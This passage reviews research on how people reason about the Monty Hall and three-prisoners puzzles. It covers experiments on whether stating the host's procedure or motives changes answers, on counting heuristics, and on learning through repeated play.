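Bar-Hillel (1989), in *How To Solve Probability Teasers*, replied that this amounts to making sure in advance that a problem has a unique solution, and that Nathan said little about how to do so. She suggested learning the mistakes people commonly make with such problems.

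Nathan is right that the *Parade* question does not determine a probability, but a vague puzzle can still have a clear best choice. If the host must show a goat but may prefer one door, for example, switching is the best choice even though its exact probability of winning is unknown.

Fallis and Lewis accept that the *Parade* question leaves out the rules, but they still think it has one answer, because puzzles have conventions. In their view, readers should assume that the events in the story happen in every game, and that possibilities are equally likely unless otherwise stated.

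These conventions lead to 2/3, and most readers of puzzles probably follow them, but applying them takes some judgement. Skeptic asks of any supposedly natural interpretation, "Natural to whom?" The host opens door 3 in the story, but Fallis and Lewis don't want readers to assume that he does so in every game. Treating the possibilities as equally likely gives 2/3 if they are the two doors the host could open, but 5/8 or 7/11 if they are the four kinds of host.

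Vos Savant's defence was that her host was an agent of chance who always opened a losing door. The contestant needs some reason to believe that he always opens a losing door, but she doesn't have to believe that he chooses at random between two goats. If she has no more reason to expect him to favour one door than the other, her average for q is 1/2 and switching still wins with probability 2/3. If she doesn't know whether he had to open a losing door, her answer depends on how likely she thinks he is to be trying to trick her.

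## Whether people take the procedure into account

Vos Savant's critics answered 1/2, but their letters rarely showed what procedure they assumed the host followed. Mueser and Granberg tested whether the host's procedure affects people's answers. They gave 328 students in an introductory economics course four hypothetical problems each, with no feedback. In every problem, the student points to door 1 and the host shows a goat behind door 3.

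Some students read that the host had promised to open one of the other doors and show a goat. Others read that he had promised to open one of the three doors at random. A third group read a version much like the one in *Parade*, which didn't state his procedure.

A contestant should switch if the host has to show a goat, and should be indifferent if he opens a door at random. If the procedure is unstated, either choice can be defended. On the first problem, with no information about the host's motives, 19% of students switched when the host had to show a goat, 18% when he opened a door at random, and 11% when the procedure was unstated. These differences were not statistically significant. Each group had only about 55 students, so the true gap between the first two figures could be as large as 15 percentage points. Even that is far less than we would expect if most students had understood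 the procedure.

About 80% of the students gave both doors a probability of 1/2. This is correct for the random host, but the students who got it right seem to have reasoned the same way as those who got it wrong. Between 75% and 90% explained that the car had to be behind one of two doors, so the chances were equal. This proportion didn't clearly depend on the procedure. Of the students who knew that the host had to show a goat, only 8% gave staying a 1/3 chance, and fewer than 2% gave switching a 2/3 chance.

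People might also assume the standard rules when a puzzle doesn't state them. This would explain why stating the rules made so little difference, but it can't explain why people answer 1/2, which is wrong under those rules unless the host would always choose the door he opened when he could open either.

### When the host's motives matter

In other problems, Mueser and Granberg added that the host wanted the student to win, or that he wanted to save the network money by making a win less likely. In some of these, the host also offered an extra $100 for switching. The table shows the percentage of students who switched.

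| Procedure the students read | No motive, first problem | Unfriendly | Friendly | Unfriendly, offers $100 | Friendly, offers $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must show a goat behind another door | 19% | 32% | 28% | 56% | 78% |
| Opens any door at random | 18% | 27% | 29% | 46% | 79% |
| Unstated | 11% | 11% | 30% | 33% | 67% |

The columns with motives come from later problems in the questionnaire, and students switched more often on later problems regardless of the procedure. The useful comparison is therefore between the friendly and unfriendly hosts.

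Without the $100, the host's motive made a clear difference only when the procedure was unstated. Sixteen of 53 students switched for the friendly host and six for the unfriendly one. This makes sense because a host can act on his motives only if he hasn't promised to follow a fixed rule. When a hostile host is free to choose, the equilibrium strategy is to stay.

Mueser and Granberg say the results fit a population in which 70% always stay, 10% always switch, and 20% switch unless an unfriendly host is free to choose what to do. Each student saw only one procedure, so the experiment can't confirm that these are three distinct groups. It does suggest that some students noticed whether the host had a choice. Noticing this is easier than working out what his rule implies about the car. Only about 30% of the students who had read that he must show a goat switched on the later problems.

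The offer of money changed the results because none of the stated procedures covered it. Even a host who had promised to show a goat could decide whether to offer the $100 after seeing which door the student picked. Students took this into account. On average, they rated switching as 5 to 14 percentage points less likely to win than staying if the host was unfriendly, and 14 to 23 points more likely if he was friendly. So people can consider what someone would have done in another situation, at least when they know what he wants.

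The probabilities that students gave don't fully explain their choices. Among those who thought the doors were equally likely, at most about a fifth switched when no money was on offer. Up to half of those who explained their choice wrote something like "My first choice is usually right." When students were asked for a similar decision in real life, about a quarter of those who answered mentioned changing an answer in a multiple-choice exam.

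Mueser and Granberg think people apply habits from two familiar situations. People are wary of offers from an opponent who knows more than they do. They also leave the relative odds of the other options unchanged when a neutral source rules one out. Both habits lead people to stay with door 1. The effect of motive is good evidence for the wariness. The evidence for the other habit is weaker, because someone who just counted the closed doors would also answer 1/2.

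### Rules of thumb in the prisoners' puzzle

People appear to do much better on the three-prisoners puzzle. Mueser and Granberg cite a 1989 study by Shimojo and Ichikawa in which nearly half the subjects said that A's chance of a pardon stays at 1/3. But Shimojo and Ichikawa concluded that people were applying rules of thumb ("subjective theorems") instead of working out what the guard would have said in each case.

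Under the no-change rule, A's chance stays the same. Under the equal-shares rule, everyone who could still have the pardon gets the same chance. The constant-ratio rule is naive conditioning. With Shimojo and Ichikawa's unequal priors, the three rules give different answers. For each rule, the last column shows how often a truthful guard who always answers would have to say "B" when A is pardoned for that rule's answer to be right.

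| How A reasons | Equal priors | Priors of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 | gA that makes the unequal-priors answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-change rule | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Constant-ratio rule | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Equal-shares rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | No such guard |
| Bayes' rule, fair guard | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/2 |

Someone who answers 1/4 or 1/3 with the unequal priors might therefore have a particular kind of biased guard in mind. Ichikawa and Takeichi tested this in 1990 by telling people the guard's preference or asking them to state it. According to Mueser and Granberg, Ichikawa and Takeichi concluded that such beliefs did not explain the answers. People who used the no-change rule kept to it even when the problem specified that the guard favoured one name, and so they answered wrongly.

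The no-change rule may be more popular in this puzzle than in Monty Hall because A usually argues for it when he persuades the guard that hearing a name will tell A nothing, whereas the Monty Hall host makes no such argument.

Minami and Mori (1997), in *Intuitive and logical understanding for probability judgment problem*, gave the version with unequal priors to female university students in the humanities. None of the 125 whose answers they analysed gave 1/5. Their wording didn't say how the guard chose between two condemned men, so 1/5 depends on assuming that he was equally likely to name either.

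They then told the students that the answer was 1/5 and asked how convincing they found it. Ichikawa had suggested that people resist this answer because they believe that removing one possibility can never make another less likely. Minami and Mori had asked some of the students beforehand whether A would be pleased or disappointed to hear B's name. These students found 1/5 more convincing, but the question didn't help them solve new versions of the puzzle. The only group that did significantly better on the new versions had read an explanation using Bayes' theorem and had not been asked how A would feel.

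### When a wrong-looking answer shows a mistake

Borhani and Green (2018), in *Identifying the occurrence or non occurrence of cognitive bias*, ask when an answer to a puzzle of this kind proves that someone has reasoned badly. A shortcut can lead to the same answer as careful reasoning. An answer may also be mistaken under one set of beliefs and correct under another, so an observer who doesn't know the person's beliefs can't tell whether the answer is mistaken.

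Their example is a car with a broken fuel gauge that shows only "Full" or "Empty". It always shows "Empty" when the tank is less than 30% full and "Full" when it is more than 70% full. In between, it might show either. The driver thinks every fuel level is equally likely, and then sees "Empty". How likely is it that the tank is less than 30% full?

The shortcut is to reason only that the tank must be at most 70% full after "Empty", which gives a 30/70, or 3/7, chance that it is nearly empty. This would be correct if the gauge always showed "Empty" between 30% and 70%. If it shows "Empty" half the time in that range, the answer is 30 / (30 + 20), or 3/5. A driver who says 3/7 after "Empty" might just have an unusual belief about the gauge. But if she would also put the chance of a nearly full tank at 3/7 after "Full", no belief about the gauge could justify both answers, because it would have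 to show both "Empty" and "Full" every time in the middle range.

We can apply the same test to Mueser and Granberg's students. With the random host, 1/2 is correct, so that answer doesn't show whether a student reasoned well. With the unstated procedure, a student who said 1/2 could have been imagining a host for whom 1/2 is correct. Even the version in which the host must show a goat doesn't say how he chooses between two goats, so a student who expected him to open door 3 whenever he could would be right to say 1/2. To rule this out, Mueser and Granberg would have had to ask what the student would have said if the host had opened door 2 instead.

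This charitable reading is unlikely, because most of the students explained their answers only by writing that two doors were left. Their choices are even less informative than the probabilities they gave, since someone who thinks the doors are equally likely can reasonably stay or switch. Borhani and Green make this point about choices in general. In the prisoners' puzzle with unequal priors, however, an answer of 1/2 is wrong whatever rule the guard follows, as long as he is truthful and always gives a name.

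### Counting the options that are left

In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav (2004) explain the popular answer as the result of three steps. People divide the situation into possibilities that seem interchangeable, eliminate those that the new information rules out, and count the rest. When one of the three doors is open, they count two possibilities and answer 1/2.

To test this, they played a card game with 104 visitors to a student centre. The deck had five cards, including one ace. The experimenter dealt two cards to the visitor and three to himself. The visitor would win $1 for ending up with the ace. The experimenter announced that he would look at his cards and turn up none, one or two cards that were not the ace. Afterwards, the visitor could trade hands with him.

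The experimenter started with a 3/5 chance of having the ace. This didn't change when he turned cards up, because he could always find two that were not the ace. But the most common answers were 3/5 when he turned up no cards, 1/2 after one and 1/3 after two. These are the answers you get by counting the face-down cards.

These answers would have been correct if he had turned up his cards without looking and happened not to reveal the ace. Suppose he turns up two of his three cards blindly in 15 games. He has the ace in nine of them and exposes it in six. The ace stays hidden in the other nine games, and he has it in three of those. The visitors were therefore treating a dealer who avoided the ace like one who didn't know where it was, although he had told them what he would do.

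In a second experiment, with 126 people, the experimenter either turned up two cards or just pointed to them and said they were not the ace. When he turned them up, 66% of people answered 1/3 and 8% gave the correct answer, 3/5. When he only pointed, 48% answered 1/3 and 26% answered 3/5. The procedure and the information were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that people eliminate the cards they see turned up.

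Counting also explains why extra doors help less than vos Savant expected with her million-door example. *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)* (Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson, 2015) describes experiments by Stibel and colleagues with 100 options, 98 of which were removed. Between 30% and 50% of people still preferred their first choice, and even those who switched typically said the chances were equal. But *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reports that a later experiment with 10 and 50 cups produced more correct probabilities than the usual three.

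Counting can give the right answer, but only if the possibilities counted are detailed enough to show what the new information excludes. Fox and Levav give the example of three job candidates, Ames, Boyd and Clark, who are equally likely to be the best. If Ames turns out to be better than Clark, counting the remaining candidates gives Ames a 1/2 chance of being the best. But there are six equally likely rankings of all three, and Ames is above Clark in three of them. Ames comes first in two of those three, so the correct answer is 2/3.

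### Seeing what the opened door depends on

Burns and Wieth offered a different explanation in 2004. They argued that people don't see how the host's choice of door depends jointly on the contestant's pick and the car's position.

They tested this with a story about three boxers, one of whom is the best. Someone bets on one boxer, the other two fight, and she may then move her bet to the winner. It is easy to see that if one of those two is the best, that boxer will win. People switched more often than in the usual puzzle, but Tubau and colleagues report that even in the most successful versions only about half switched, and fewer than 20% gave the correct probabilities.

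This supports Burns and Wieth's explanation, but only as part of the answer. It also fits an explanation based on counting, since a clearer story may help people count the right possibilities. Hattori (2014), in *The equiprobability heuristic and causality in reasoning and judgment*, similarly reports that making the causes clear helped people solve difficult problems like Monty Hall, and connects this to their habit of assuming equal probabilities.

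A more direct approach is to ask people to think like the host. In 2003, Krauss and Wang had people imagine opening a door as the host for each place the car could be. Tubau and colleagues report that the proportion who correctly justified switching rose from 3% to 39%. Tubau and Alonso used a card game between two opponents, one of whom had to show a card that wasn't the ace. Nobody correctly justified switching in the standard puzzle, but 25% did in the card game, and 60% did when they also had to list who could have the ace.

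In another study that Tubau and colleagues describe, participants had to give the probability that at least one of the two unpicked cards was not the ace. Only 25% gave the right answer, which is 1 because there was a single ace. It is hard for people who miss this to see that the host can always keep his promise to show a goat.

Terao found a similar difficulty among 68 students who had just studied probability and Bayes' theorem for two weeks. 87% of them could solve an ordinary problem about drawing a ball from one of two boxes. He then gave them the prisoners' puzzle with unequal priors and told them that the guard was truthful and fair. Before calculating anything, they had to imagine being the guard and say how they would answer A in each of three cases, one for each man who might be freed.

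Only 25% described the guard's answers correctly in all three cases, and 18% went on to find that A's chance was 1/5. After Terao showed them what the guard would say, the share who found 1/5 rose to 34%. On the first attempt, 12 of the 16 students who drew a correct diagram of the possible cases got the right answer, and none of the other 52 students did. Most of these students knew how to apply Bayes' theorem, so the main obstacle was working out the procedure from the story.

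Terao also found less evidence of students using rules of thumb than earlier research had suggested. The students gave 17 different wrong answers on their first attempt. The familiar 1/3, 1/4 and 1/2 were among the most common, but few of the written solutions showed a student using one of these rules.

Comparing two procedures helps people notice the difference between them. Idson and colleagues gave 95 students two problems. In one, the host always opens another door and shows a goat. In the other, he does so only if the contestant has picked the car. The right choice is to switch in the first and stay in the second. Saenen and colleagues report that students gave more correct answers when they saw the problems side by side than when they saw one after the other. Mueser and Granberg's students each saw only one procedure, which may be one reason the rules had so little effect on them.

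### What people learn by playing repeatedly

In a 1995 study by Granberg and Brown, 87% of people new to the game kept their first door, according to *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix*. Granberg and Brown, and Friedman in 1998, found that playing repeatedly makes people switch more, but Mueser and Granberg note that many people still kept their first door after many rounds. Borhani and Green put the proportion of biased responses at about 90% initially and roughly 50% after many repetitions.

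Friedman expected people to choose rationally with enough experience. One obstacle is their reluctance to switch. People regret a loss more after switching than after staying, and Tubau and colleagues describe a study in which players overestimated how often they had switched and lost. In another experiment, players could keep their door or take both of the others, with no door opened. They switched only 58% of the time, although switching obviously doubled their chance of winning.

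Players can learn to switch without understanding why it works. Pigeons also learn to switch, and in one comparison they ended up switching more often than people. People's judgments of the probabilities improve much less than their choices. Tubau and colleagues found no study in which repeated play alone improved people's reasoning about the probabilities. In one experiment, people played 100 rounds with continuous feedback. Showing some of them separate results for switching and staying made them switch more but didn't improve their probability estimates.

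After about 250 rounds of another version, only one of 17 players came close to explaining the best strategy, and that player just described which boxes to click. Some players in a study by Tubau and Alonso noticed that switching won more often, but they typically decided the computer program was biased in favour of switching and still thought the two doors should have had equal chances.
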